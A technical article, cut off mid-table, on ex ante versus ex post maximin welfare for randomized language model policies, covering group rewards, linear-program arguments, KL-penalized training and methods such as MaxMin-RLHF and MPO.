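# Ex ante and ex post welfare for stochastic language model policies

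## Random outputs, group rewards and two ways to measure welfare

Ex ante ("before the event") welfare and ex post ("after the event") welfare are two measures of how well a randomized decision serves the people it affects. To measure welfare ex ante, an evaluator works out what each person or group can expect on average, then combines those expectations into one figure. To measure it ex post, the evaluator combines what everyone receives under each possible outcome, then averages over the outcomes. Economists have argued over the two measures for decades. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, trace the part of the dispute that concerns equality to a two-person example that the economist Peter Diamond published in 1967.

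The distinction matters for language models because their outputs are random. A model assigns probabilities to many possible replies, and its software draws one of them. When groups of people want different replies to the same question, a developer who wants to treat the groups fairly has to decide whether to judge fairness by the probabilities or by the reply drawn. The choice makes no difference under some fairness rules, but under maximin, which makes the worst-off group's reward as high as possible, it can reverse which of two models is judged better.

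### How a language model draws its reply

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The software samples one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The scores at each step depend on the text so far, so one different draw early on can lead to a quite different reply.

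Before the softmax, the software divides every token's score by a number called the temperature. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that a temperature of 1 leaves the model's learned distribution unchanged, while as the temperature approaches 0, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token and the choice becomes deterministic. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being chosen over the other at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and more than 99.99% at 0.1. Developers also exclude unlikely tokens by keeping either the k most probable tokens or the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total.

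Randomness of this kind is a design choice, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes it from randomness in the computing system, which persists even at temperature 0. Users of commercial models may encounter both. AWS's *Request and Response* documentation for Claude models gives a default temperature of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial interfaces return varying answers even at temperature 0. Users can't always turn the sampling down, since Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature they set, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*.

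Together, these steps fix a probability for every complete reply to a given prompt. In reinforcement learning, this assignment of probabilities is called a policy. In the notation of *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on combining people's judgments of model outputs, a stochastic policy π gives each prompt x a distribution π(·|x) over responses. A policy is deterministic if, for every prompt, one response has probability 1. A policy that gives positive probability to two or more responses to the same prompt is a mixture, or lottery.

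### From comparisons to group rewards

Developers shape a policy after its initial training largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see two responses to a prompt and mark the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, a function r that assigns a number to each response, by choosing the rewards that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. These probabilities usually come from the Bradley–Terry model, under which an annotator prefers response y to response y′ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))). A reward gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of preferring the higher-reward response, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only differences in reward enter the formula, so adding 100 to every reward would fit the data equally well.

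In the last step, the developers train the policy to earn a high expected reward, which is the probability-weighted average of its responses' rewards. They subtract a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the policy moves away from the model they started with. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal solution in closed form, with the new probability of a response proportional to its old probability times exp(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training favors reward. If the starting model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1, the trained policy splits 73 to 27 with β at 1 and about 99.3 to 0.7 with β at 5. The lower-scoring response always keeps some probability, so the optimum of ordinary training is already a lottery, though often a very uneven one.

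A single reward model treats disagreement among annotators as noise around one shared opinion. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two parties and three responses. Half the population values the responses at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Every pair of responses splits the pooled comparisons evenly, so a single reward fitted to them cannot identify the middle response as the compromise. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trained one reward model on comparisons from two groups of simulated annotators and varied the groups' sizes. With equal groups, the model predicted about 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, accuracy was about 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, below the 50% expected from guessing. Because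 GPT-4 played the annotators, these figures illustrate the effect of pooling but do not measure it in real groups.

Both papers address this by fitting a separate reward function for each group. Zhong and colleagues assume that the data record which party made each comparison. Chakraborty and colleagues don't need these labels. Their procedure assigns each annotator to the reward model that makes that annotator's choices most probable, refits each model on its assigned annotators, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Both methods give each response one number per group, called its group reward. Whether rewards fitted this way can meaningfully be averaged is disputed, but the definitions below assume they can.

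### The two objectives

With several group rewards in hand, a developer needs a welfare function to turn them into one figure. The utilitarian sum adds them up. Maximin takes the smallest. Since the policy is random, there is also an average to take, and the two operations can come in either order. Write r_g(y) for the reward of response y to group g, and E for the average over the responses that the policy may draw. For maximin the two objectives are:

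- Ex ante: the minimum over groups of E[r_g(y)].
- Ex post: E[the minimum over groups of r_g(y)].

Several literatures use these two measures under different names. *Fair Prophets* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, 2026), a paper on allocating resources to claimants who appear one after another, calls them ex ante and ex post. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call them "scalarization of the expected return" and "expected scalarized return", respectively. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) illustrates the difference with two policies and a rule that multiplies two objectives together. One policy's expected return is 50% higher than the other's in both objectives, but the product of its returns is zero in every episode. That policy scores higher than the other if we average returns before multiplying them, and lower if we multiply first. *It's a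 matter of timescale* (2026) recommends applying the welfare function before averaging when the function expresses fairness or risk in complete outcomes.

Work on language models has mostly used the ex ante order, often without saying so. Chakraborty and colleagues maximize the smallest of the groups' expected rewards, less the usual penalty, and Zhong and colleagues compute each party's expected value before applying a welfare function. (Both average over prompts as well as responses. With a single prompt, as in the example below, only the response is random.) *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the opposite, ex post order. It treats each dimension of the reward as a user and maximizes expected welfare. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) evaluates a deterministic policy by the worst-off person's utility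 from the one statement produced, and a stochastic policy by everyone's expected utilities.

"Ex post" has a different meaning here than in the literature on dividing goods fairly, where an ex post guarantee usually has to hold in every realization. The ex post welfare defined here is an average over realizations, so a policy can score well on it and still occasionally produce a very bad outcome. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026) make the same distinction for their own ex post criterion in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*.

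### An example with two groups and three responses

Suppose that two groups, A and B, care about how a model answers a contested question, and that the model has three possible responses. Response P gives A a reward of 10 and B a reward of 0, Q gives A 0 and B 10, and C, a compromise, gives each group 4. Five policies show how the measures behave.

| Policy | Expected reward, A | Expected reward, B | Sum | Maximin ex ante | Maximin ex post |
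|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always P | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Always Q | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Always C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| P or Q, even chances | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| P or C, even chances | 7 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 2 |

The two maximin values are equal for a deterministic policy because there is nothing to average, but they differ for the even mixture of P and Q. Before the draw, each group's expected reward is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so the mixture's ex ante value is 5. After the draw, one group has 0 whichever response came out, so its ex post value is 0. The compromise scores 4 on both measures, so the mixture is better ex ante and worse ex post. No other policy over these three responses has a higher ex ante value than the mixture, but ex post it ties with a policy that always favors the same group.

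Barak and Talgam-Cohen give a similar example about where to put a public facility. Two people live at opposite ends of a line, each at distance 1 from its middle, and each wants the facility close to home. Tossing a coin to choose between the two homes gives each person an expected distance of 1, the same as the midpoint, but the person who loses the toss ends up at distance 2. The coin toss is therefore as good as the midpoint on the ex ante measure and twice as bad on the ex post measure.

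The same tie occurs in the three-response case of Zhong and colleagues. They say that Egalitarian aggregation (their name for maximin) selects the middle response, which gives both parties ½. An even lottery between the two extreme responses also gives each party an expected ½, and their egalitarian objective gives both options the same score because it uses expected values. Their guarantees for learned rewards cover only deterministic policies, which excludes the lottery. If lotteries were allowed, the objective would rank this one above a compromise worth 0.49 to each party.

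### Where the measures must agree, and which is larger

The table has only one column for the sum because averaging before or after adding gives the same result: E[r_A + r_B] = E[r_A] + E[r_B]. In the mixture of P and Q, the total is 10 after either draw, so it averages 10. Before the draw each group expects 5, which also adds up to 10. The same holds with any number of groups and with fixed weights on them. Dütting and colleagues note the agreement for their own utilitarian case. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, the economist Myerson (1981) proves a result in the converse direction: a social choice rule must be utilitarian if it satisfies a linearity condition and never picks an option when another would be better for everyone. He interprets the linearity condition in terms of whether welfare is analyzed before or after the uncertainty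 resolves.

Ex ante and ex post welfare can therefore differ only when the welfare function is nonlinear, and maximin is the extreme case. A milder rule adds up the square roots of the groups' rewards, so that an extra point counts for more with a group that has little. Under this rule, the compromise scores 2 + 2 = 4 both ex ante and ex post. The even mixture of P and Q scores √5 + √5, about 4.47, ex ante, and √10, about 3.16, ex post. The mixture therefore ranks above the compromise ex ante and below it ex post, as it does under maximin.

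Under maximin, the ex post value never exceeds the ex ante value. Whatever response the model draws, the smallest reward is no larger than any given group's reward, so the average of the smallest rewards is no larger than that group's average. This holds for every group, including the one with the lowest average, which is the ex ante value. Because the minimum is a concave function, the result is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which a concave function of an average is at least the average of the function. Barak and Talgam-Cohen state the inequality the other way round because they measure costs and look at the largest.

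The two values are equal exactly when some one group is worst off, or tied for worst off, under every response that the policy might give. In the last row of the table, for example, group B gets 0 under P and ties at 4 under C, and both measures equal 2. The measures differ only if the worst-off group changes with the response drawn, and the size of the gap reflects how much each group's good draws offset its bad ones.

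The gap can be very wide in harder problems. Dütting and colleagues study a decision maker who divides a fixed budget among n claimants, learns the value of serving each one only when that claimant's turn comes, and cannot take anything back. They compare this decision maker with a "prophet" who sees all the values in advance. If the decision maker knows the probability distributions of the values, some strategy secures at least half of the prophet's ex ante welfare for every welfare function in a family that runs from the sum to the minimum. For the functions in this family that put the most weight on the worst-off, the ex post guarantee falls to 1/n, which an even split of the budget achieves without any knowledge of the values or their distributions.

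In the example, the choice between a coin toss and a compromise depends on whether rewards are averaged before or after welfare is computed, and arithmetic alone cannot settle which order is right. Does maximin over expected rewards favor lotteries in general, or only with numbers as convenient as these? When a model answers a million people, is the realized outcome a single reply, one user's experience, or all the replies together? If a group loses a fair draw, does the chance it had of winning still count for anything, and what must a rule give up to count it? Can a reward fitted to comparisons be meaningfully averaged, and which training methods produce lotteries on purpose? Do the people who receive the answers choose a lottery when it is the fair option, and is it acceptable to give two users opposite answers to the same question so that their groups fare equally well?

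## Why maximin over expected rewards favors mixed policies

Under maximin over expected rewards, the best policy is a lottery for a wide range of rewards, not only for the round numbers of P, Q and C. With two groups, a single response can be the best policy only if it gives both groups exactly the same reward or is the worse-off group's favorite. Two fitted rewards will almost never be exactly equal, so some mixture does better than any one response unless one group is worse off than the other even under its own favorite. Writing the problem as a linear program shows this, and also shows how many responses the mixture needs.

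### One prompt as a linear program

A linear program is an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. Take one prompt with n possible responses, and write p_j for the probability that the policy gives to response y_j. The minimum over groups isn't linear, but a new variable t, a level that every group's expected reward must reach, can replace it. The program is then to maximize t under two conditions:

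- For every group g, p_1 r_g(y_1) + … + p_n r_g(y_n) ≥ t.
- The probabilities are at least 0 and add up to 1.

The largest possible t is the ex ante maximin value. In the example, the group conditions are 10p_P + 4p_C ≥ t for A and 10p_Q + 4p_C ≥ t for B. Adding them gives 10(p_P + p_Q) + 8p_C ≥ 2t. Since p_P + p_Q = 1 − p_C, this simplifies to t ≤ 5 − p_C. Any probability on the compromise C lowers this upper bound on t, so the best policy never uses C and splits its probability evenly between P and Q.

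This linear program has an optimum at a corner of the region its constraints allow. It has n + 1 variables, so at least n + 1 constraints hold as equalities at a corner. With m groups, the condition that the probabilities add up to 1 supplies one equality, and the group conditions supply at most m. At least n − m probabilities must therefore equal 0, so the corner policy gives positive probability to at most m responses. With two groups, for example, a lottery over at most two responses is enough, however many responses the model could write.

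### Group weights that make responses tie

The minimax theorem of game theory gives a second view of the same program. Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then assigns each group a weight. The weights are at least 0 and add up to 1, and the opponent wants the weighted average of the groups' expected rewards to be as low as possible. The opponent's best move is to put all the weight on the worst-off group, so the resulting average is the smallest expected reward. By the theorem, the best value that a policy can secure is the same if the opponent has to choose the weights first:

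max over policies (min over weights) = min over weights (max over policies).

With fixed weights, a policy can do no better than always giving the response with the highest weighted reward, so it needs no lottery. The problem becomes finding the weights that make this maximum as low as possible.

If group A in the example has weight w and group B has weight 1 − w, response P is worth 10w, Q is worth 10(1 − w), and C is always worth 4. The value of the best response is lowest at w = ½, where P and Q are both worth 5. This minimum equals the ex ante value of the even mixture of P and Q.

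At the optimal weights, every response in the mixture is tied for the highest weighted reward, since putting probability on a lower one would pull the average below the program's value. Every group with a positive weight is tied for worst off, since putting weight on a better-off group would push the average above that value. The rule for two groups follows. If always giving one response is the best policy and it leaves A worse off than B, then B's weight must be 0. All the weight is then on A, so the response must be the one A likes best.

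The tie also explains why a weighted sum can't replace maximin. At w = ½, P, Q and every mixture of the two have the same weighted sum, so maximizing it gives no reason to choose the even mixture over always answering P. At any other weight, one partisan response has the highest sum.

If a compromise answer C gives both groups a reward c, its weighted reward is c at any weights, and it replaces the mixture once c exceeds 5. Below 5, the mixture is better under maximin, although any single draw from it leaves one group worse off than C would. An uneven compromise usually joins the mixture instead of replacing it. For example, if C gives A 7 and B 4, always answering C leaves B at 4, while the best policy answers C about 77% of the time and Q about 23%, which gives each group 70/13, or about 5.38.

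Compromise becomes more attractive as the number of groups grows. If each of three groups has a favorite response worth 10 to it and 0 to the others, an even lottery over the favorites gives each group an expected reward of 3.33, so a compromise worth 4 to everyone is better. With only two groups, the lottery gives each group 5 and is better than the same compromise.

The ex post objective, by contrast, always has a deterministic optimum. Each response has a smallest group reward (0 for P, 0 for Q and 4 for C), and the ex post value of a policy is the probability-weighted average of these numbers. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so always giving the response whose smallest reward is highest, here C, is at least as good as any mixed policy. The same argument applies to any welfare function that is computed for each response and then averaged.

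### Three places for the minimum

A deployed model answers many prompts, so an evaluator averages over prompts as well as responses. The minimum over groups can then be taken at three points in the calculation. The reward of group g is r_g(x, y) when the model answers prompt x with response y.

- Global minimum: average each group's reward over all prompts and responses, then take the smallest average, min_g E_x E_y[r_g(x, y)].
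- Per-prompt minimum: find the smallest expected reward on each prompt, then average over prompts, E_x[min_g E_y[r_g(x, y)]].
- Per-response minimum: find the smallest reward under each response, then average over responses and prompts, E_x E_y[min_g r_g(x, y)].

The per-response minimum is the ex post objective. The global and per-prompt minimums are ex ante because they average over the responses the model might draw before comparing groups. For a given policy, the global minimum is at least as large as the per-prompt minimum, which is at least as large as the per-response minimum. Suppose two equally common prompts both have the responses P, Q and C, with the rewards from the example.

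| Policy | Global minimum | Per-prompt minimum | Per-response minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P on one prompt, Q on the other | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Even mixture of P and Q on both | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C on both | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under the global minimum, a deterministic policy matches the lottery by favoring A on one prompt and B on the other. It can beat the lottery when the groups care more about different prompts. Suppose that on the first prompt A's favorite response gives A 10 and B's favorite gives B 6, and that on the second prompt these numbers are 6 and 10. A group gets 0 when the policy chooses the other group's favorite. Giving each group its favorite on the prompt where it gains 10 yields an average of 5 for both groups, and no other policy maximizes the global minimum.

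Maximizing the minimum expected reward on each prompt separately rules out such an exchange. On the first prompt, it gives A's favorite a probability of 37.5%, which equalizes the expected rewards at 3.75, and it does the reverse on the second prompt. The group with more at stake gets the smaller chance of its preferred answer because it needs a lower probability to reach the same expected reward.

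### At most m − 1 prompts need a lottery

The corner argument extends to many prompts and limits how much randomness the global minimum requires. Suppose there are K prompts and N prompt–response pairs. The program's variables are the N probabilities and t, so at least N + 1 constraints hold as equalities at a corner. K of these are the conditions that each prompt's probabilities add up to 1, and at most m are group conditions. The rest set at least N + 1 − K − m probabilities to 0, which leaves at most K + m − 1 positive ones. Each prompt needs at least one positive probability, so at most m − 1 prompts can be lotteries, with more than one possible response.

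With two groups, then, some optimal policy randomizes on at most one prompt, however many prompts the model answers. If three equally common prompts all have the rewards from the example, the policy can answer P on the first, answer Q on the second, and toss a coin between P and Q on the third, which gives each group an average reward of 5. The fairest deterministic policy answers C on the third prompt instead and gives each group 4.67.

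The loss from requiring a deterministic policy shrinks as the number of prompts grows. With m groups, K equally common prompts and rewards between 0 and R, replacing each remaining lottery with one of its responses changes a group's average by at most (m − 1)R/K. For two groups, rewards up to 10 and 1,000 prompts, that is at most 0.01. The bound isn't useful if one prompt makes up a large share of the traffic. It also doesn't apply to the per-prompt minimum, which involves solving a separate program for each prompt and may need a lottery on every one.

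A similar count appears in the theory of constrained Markov decision processes, where a decision maker chooses an action in each of a series of states to maximize one total reward while keeping other totals within set limits. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* that with M constraints, some optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a policy without randomness. The result applies here if each prompt is a state, each response is an action, and the goal is to maximize one group's average reward while requiring each of the other m − 1 groups to reach the maximin value. Some maximin policy therefore needs at most m − 1 extra responses.

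Their theorem also covers sequential decisions, such as a model's choice of one token after another. If the state is the text so far and replies have a maximum length, an optimal policy needs to randomize at no more than m − 1 of the partial texts it could write. It may still have to draw often, because it draws again each time it reaches one of them. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* describes a different class of optimal policies, in which the number of constraints also limits the randomization along any single path.

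In the limit of very many prompts, randomness can become unnecessary. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) proves that a deterministic optimal policy exists when the initial distribution and the transition probabilities are atomless, meaning that no single state has positive probability. For a language model, this would mean that no two users ever typed exactly the same prompt.

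### Replacing a lottery with a fixed rule

Training a classifier under fairness constraints often produces a stochastic one, so researchers have studied how to remove this kind of randomness. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan, 2019) proves lower and upper bounds on how closely a deterministic classifier can approximate a stochastic one. According to *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021), the lower bound depends on how much probability rests on atoms, here single values of the classifier's underlying score that occur with positive probability. The (m − 1)R/K bound follows the same pattern, with lotteries harder to replace on common prompts than on rare ones.

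One of their methods uses a hash function, which turns each input into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. The classifier compares this number with the probability that the stochastic classifier would have used. The resulting rule gives the right proportions over many different inputs, and it always gives the same input the same answer. In a summary published by NeurIPS (2019), a reviewer wrote that the hashed classifiers performed close to the stochastic ones in experiments and better than a simple threshold.

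Hashing can treat similar inputs very differently, which matters even more for language. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) reports that the construction by Cotter and colleagues typically gives similar people very different predictions, as they also observed. Applied to a language model, the same construction could give opposite partisan answers to two phrasings of one question. Users would see the model contradict itself, even though each group would receive its fair share of answers overall.

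A second approach, used in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), fixes the weights on the fairness constraints at the optimal values found in training and then picks the single best class for each input instead of randomizing. This works well when few inputs have tied classes. With the rewards in the example, fixing w at ½ leaves P and Q tied at 5, and always choosing either one gives one group nothing.

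Some lotteries have a purpose unrelated to balancing groups. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) studies decisions such as loans. If the lender knows every applicant's true chance of repaying, a fixed cutoff for each group maximizes profit while equalizing the groups' average benefits. Real lenders rely on imperfect predictions and learn only about the applicants they accept, so a strict cutoff can leave an early mistake about a group uncorrected. The paper recommends stochastic decisions because they produce information about people whom a fixed rule would always refuse, a reason that applies even if the lender doesn't care about fairness.

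### Randomness that comes from the KL penalty

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty in ordinary training is a separate source of randomness. If the penalty has weight τ, the reciprocal of the β in Halpern and colleagues' formula, the objective is the smallest expected reward minus τ times the divergence. For fixed group weights, the same formula gives the best policy, with exp(weighted reward/τ) in place of exp(βr). The correct group weights are those that minimize the resulting optimum, as in the case without a penalty.

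In the example, symmetry makes the weights ½ each, so P and Q each have a weighted reward of 5 and C has a weighted reward of 4. With τ = 1 and a starting model that gives all three responses equal probability, the trained probabilities are proportional to e⁵, e⁵ and e⁴, which works out to 0.422 each for P and Q and 0.155 for C. Each group's expected reward is about 4.85, slightly below the 5 under the unpenalized lottery. The table compares this policy with others under the same starting model.

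| Objective | Reward of C to each group | P | Q | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, no penalty | 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Ex ante, τ = 1 | 4 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 |
| Ex ante, no penalty | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ex ante, τ = 1 | 6 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.576 |
| Ex post, no penalty | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ex post, τ = 1 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.965 |

When C is worth 6, maximin alone would always choose it, so the 42% chance of a partisan answer comes entirely from the penalty. When C is worth 4, maximin alone would randomize between P and Q, and the penalty gives C some probability too. So we can't infer from variation in a trained model's answers that fairness between groups caused it. Lowering τ separates the two causes. At τ = 0.1, with C worth 4, the probability of C falls to about 0.00002, while P and Q still share the rest equally.

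The penalty also removes the m − 1 limit, because every response the starting model could give keeps some probability on every prompt. It can also distinguish policies with the same global minimum. On two prompts with the rewards from the example, answering P on one and Q on the other gives each group an average of 5, as does an even lottery on both. With τ = 1, however, the fixed answers score about 3.90 after the penalty, the even lottery about 4.59 and the best policy about 4.76. As τ shrinks toward 0, the trained policy approaches the even lottery on both prompts, although the fixed answers would be just as fair to the groups on average.

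This preference for mixing depends on near-ties in weighted reward. In the case where each group has more at stake on one prompt, the weighted rewards of the two responses are 5 and 3. Training with τ = 1 from equal probabilities gives the better response a probability of 88%, and a smaller τ makes the choice almost certain.

The sampling temperature can undo this balance. If a policy gives P, Q and C with probabilities 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155, and the three differ in their first token, then at a temperature near 0 it will always give whichever of P and Q has the slightly higher score. One group's expected reward then falls to 0. A policy trained for ex ante fairness stays fair in that sense only if the deployed model samples at roughly the temperature assumed in training.

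### How MaxMin-RLHF trains a policy

MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, introduced maximin over group rewards into the training of language models in 2024. Part of their case for it is a lower bound on how far a policy trained on one pooled reward falls short of a group's own best policy. The bound grows as the group's share of the population shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive. Their algorithm has four steps:

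1. Learn a reward model for each group from the annotators' comparisons.
2. Estimate each group's expected reward under the current policy and find the group with the lowest one.
3. Update the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, to raise that group's expected reward minus the KL penalty.
4. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Step 2 also averages over prompts, so the algorithm uses the global minimum. The objective allows the policy to favor A on some prompts and B on others.

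The algorithm has no explicit group weights, but the share of updates that each group receives plays the same role. If the policy in the example leans toward P, group B is worse off, and updates for B raise the probability of Q until A falls behind. Small steps should keep the policy close to the point where both groups are equally well off, which is the penalized mixture. Improving only the worst-off group is subgradient ascent, a standard way to maximize a minimum. Its convergence guarantees assume that the policy can set each probability directly, which a neural network cannot do.

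Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model, writing movie reviews. A simulated majority of 80% wanted positive reviews and a minority of 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single pooled reward produced reviews that were positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The experiment shows that the method protects a minority's preference, but it doesn't test the case for a lottery, because a short, positive review satisfies both groups, like a compromise whose reward is high enough to beat any mixture.

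A larger test used Tulu2-7B and three pairs of groups with different preferences. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers to 50 test prompts with the original model's answers. In one pair, MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of comparisons for one group and 60% for the other. A model trained on pooled preference data, in which the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, won 55.1% and 45.1%. The other two pairs showed a similar pattern. Across all three, the smaller group's average win rate was about 57% with MaxMin-RLHF and 45% with the pooled model.

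The advantage over a balanced pooled model was smaller. When the two groups contributed equal numbers of annotators, pooled training won 52% of comparisons for the second group of the first pair, and MaxMin-RLHF won 60%. If each rate rests on at most 50 comparisons, its standard error is at least about 7 percentage points, so this test can't reliably detect a difference of 8. The win rates are also averages, so they can't distinguish a model that always finds an acceptable compromise from one that pleases each group half the time, which is the distinction between ex post and ex ante welfare.

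### Later versions

Later methods from 2025 kept the expectation inside the minimum but changed how to find or estimate the policy. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) applied a minimax theorem to the penalized objective to swap the order of choosing the policy and the weights. For fixed weights, the best policy has a closed form. To get a response's probability, take its probability under each group's own trained model, raise it to the power of that group's weight, multiply the results across groups, and normalize. The developer then only has to find the weights, without further reinforcement learning.

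In the example, with τ = 1, a model trained for A alone would answer P 99.7% of the time and C about 0.25%, and a model trained for B alone would answer C equally rarely. Raising each model's probabilities to the power ½, multiplying them and normalizing gives the same 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155 as before. C rises to 15.5% because each model gives it a much higher probability than it gives the other model's favorite. Choosing one of the two models at random for each reply, as some methods do with system prompts, would leave C at 0.25%.

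Wang and colleagues also rescale the rewards before comparing them, because otherwise a group with uniformly low rewards would determine the result. They tested the method on objectives instead of groups of people, training Qwen 2.5-7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with the untrained reference's. With τ = 0.5, MPO's lowest win rate across the three objectives was 53.1%, against 46.1% for MaxMin-RLHF. With τ = 0.1 the figures were 46.3% and 44.6%, so both methods lost to the reference more often than they won on their weakest objective.

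The learned weight on humor was close to 0 in one run. Wang and colleagues explain that the model trained for harmlessness already earned a high humor reward. The minimax argument predicts this low weight, because a group or objective that is never worst off gets no weight.

*Projection Optimization* (2025) covers maximin as one of a family of rules. It trains the policy to bring the vector of expected rewards close to a target set, whose shape depends on a parameter p. At p = −∞, with a suitable target, the trained policy comes close to the best penalized maximin value. The measure of success still depends on expected rewards, so this method can also favor a lottery over a compromise.

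The quality of the reward estimates limits all these methods. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) examines whether MaxMin-RLHF remains fair when the minority supplies little data, and attributes its shortcomings to inaccurate estimates. It learns features common to all groups, so that data from the majority can improve the minority's reward model. MaxMin-RLHF is the special case in which the groups share no features.

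Maximin gives a group more than an equal chance of its favorite answer if training underestimates the group's reward for that answer, and less if training overestimates it. For example, if training estimates B's reward for Q as 8 instead of 10, then, ignoring the penalty, maximin gives P a probability of 4/9 and Q 5/9. Both groups then appear to have an expected reward of 4.44, but B's is actually 5.56.

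### When randomization widens the available trade-offs

A developer who also wants some other goal, such as profit or accuracy, has to weigh it against fairness, and a lottery may improve the trade-off. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) examines this for yes-or-no decisions such as granting a loan. The decision maker and the people subject to the decision each get a utility from every combination of decision and outcome. A social planner then makes an ex ante judgment of the groups' expected utilities, based on either the differences between them (an egalitarian planner) or the smallest of them (a Rawlsian planner, who applies maximin).

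For each policy, Gupta and colleagues plot the decision maker's utility against the planner's. A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy makes one party better off without making the other worse off. Their main proposition is that stochastic policies extend the front exactly when the front of deterministic policies is not concave. Suppose three cutoffs give a bank profits of 0, 5 and 10 and give the worst-off group 10, 4 and 2. Tossing a coin between the two extreme cutoffs gives the bank an expected profit of 5, the same as the middle cutoff, but gives the worst-off group at least 6 in expectation instead of 4.

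They then derive two conditions from the proposition. With an egalitarian planner, randomization helps if the decision maker gains much more from a good approval than it loses from a bad one. With a Rawlsian planner, it helps if that asymmetry holds and the decision maker's interests conflict with those of at least one group. They conclude that the deterministic and stochastic fronts coincide in the remaining cases.

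Their experiments on five datasets about credit, hiring and medical care fit this pattern. They scored each class of policies by the share of the trade-off space it covers. With an egalitarian planner and one rule for all groups, randomization raised the score from 0.26 to 0.47 on synthetic credit data and from 0.02 to 0.31 on the Home Credit dataset. With a Rawlsian planner and the same restriction, it raised no dataset's score by more than 0.01 on the data used to choose the policies.

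The conclusion that the fronts otherwise coincide is too strong for maximin. Gupta and colleagues prove that a mixture of two policies gives the Rawlsian planner at least the average of what the two policies give. The mixture can give much more than that average, so randomizing can help even when the deterministic front is concave. The example with P and Q is a counterexample in their setting. Let P be the decision "yes" and Q the decision "no," and let the decision maker be indifferent between them. Either decision alone gives the worst-off group 0, so the deterministic front is a single point. Tossing a coin raises the worst-off group's expected reward to 5 without making the decision maker worse off. The asymmetry condition in Gupta and colleagues' result is therefore not necessary for randomization to help.

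The gains on loan data are probably small because the two groups have the same payoffs. In the synthetic credit data, applicants from both groups gain 10 from a loan that they repay, lose 5 from one that they can't repay, and lose 1 if they are refused a loan that they would have repaid. A cutoff that suits one group will often suit the other, so the same group tends to be worst off under every cutoff, and a lottery between cutoffs helps little. On a contested question, where each group wants the reply that the other rejects, the worst-off group changes with the reply, and the gain from a lottery can be as large as in the example.

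## What counts as a realized outcome: one draw for everyone, per user or per reply

The even mixture of P and Q scores 0 ex post only if both groups receive the same response. But a deployed model answers its users separately, so a user in group A may get P while a user in group B gets Q, which gives both of them 10. Ex post welfare therefore depends on how many people and replies a single draw covers, which the policy's probabilities don't specify.

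Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, sets out such problems as a table with a row for each person and a column for each possible outcome of the chance event. The ex ante calculation starts with the rows, and the ex post calculation starts with the columns. Changing whether one draw covers everyone, one user or one reply rearranges the good and bad results within each row. Each row's average stays the same, so the ex ante value does too, but the columns change, so the ex post value can change.

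### Four ways to run the same lottery

Suppose that groups A and B have 1,000 users each, that every user has the rewards of their group, and that each user asks 100 contested questions, all with responses like P, Q and C. An operator who wants an even lottery between P and Q could run it in four ways:

- One shared coin: the operator tosses once and gives everybody either a model that always answers P or a model that always answers Q.
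- One draw per user: the operator tosses a coin for each user and gives that user the same model from then on.
- One draw per reply: the model samples afresh each time.
- One public text per question: the operator tosses a coin for each question and publishes a single answer, which both groups read.

Every user's expected reward is 5 on every question under all four designs, so the ex ante value is always 5. The table compares the designs' realized outcomes, with each figure averaged over the possible results of the draws.

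| Design | Worse-off group, 1 question | Worse-off group, 100 questions | Worst-off user, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
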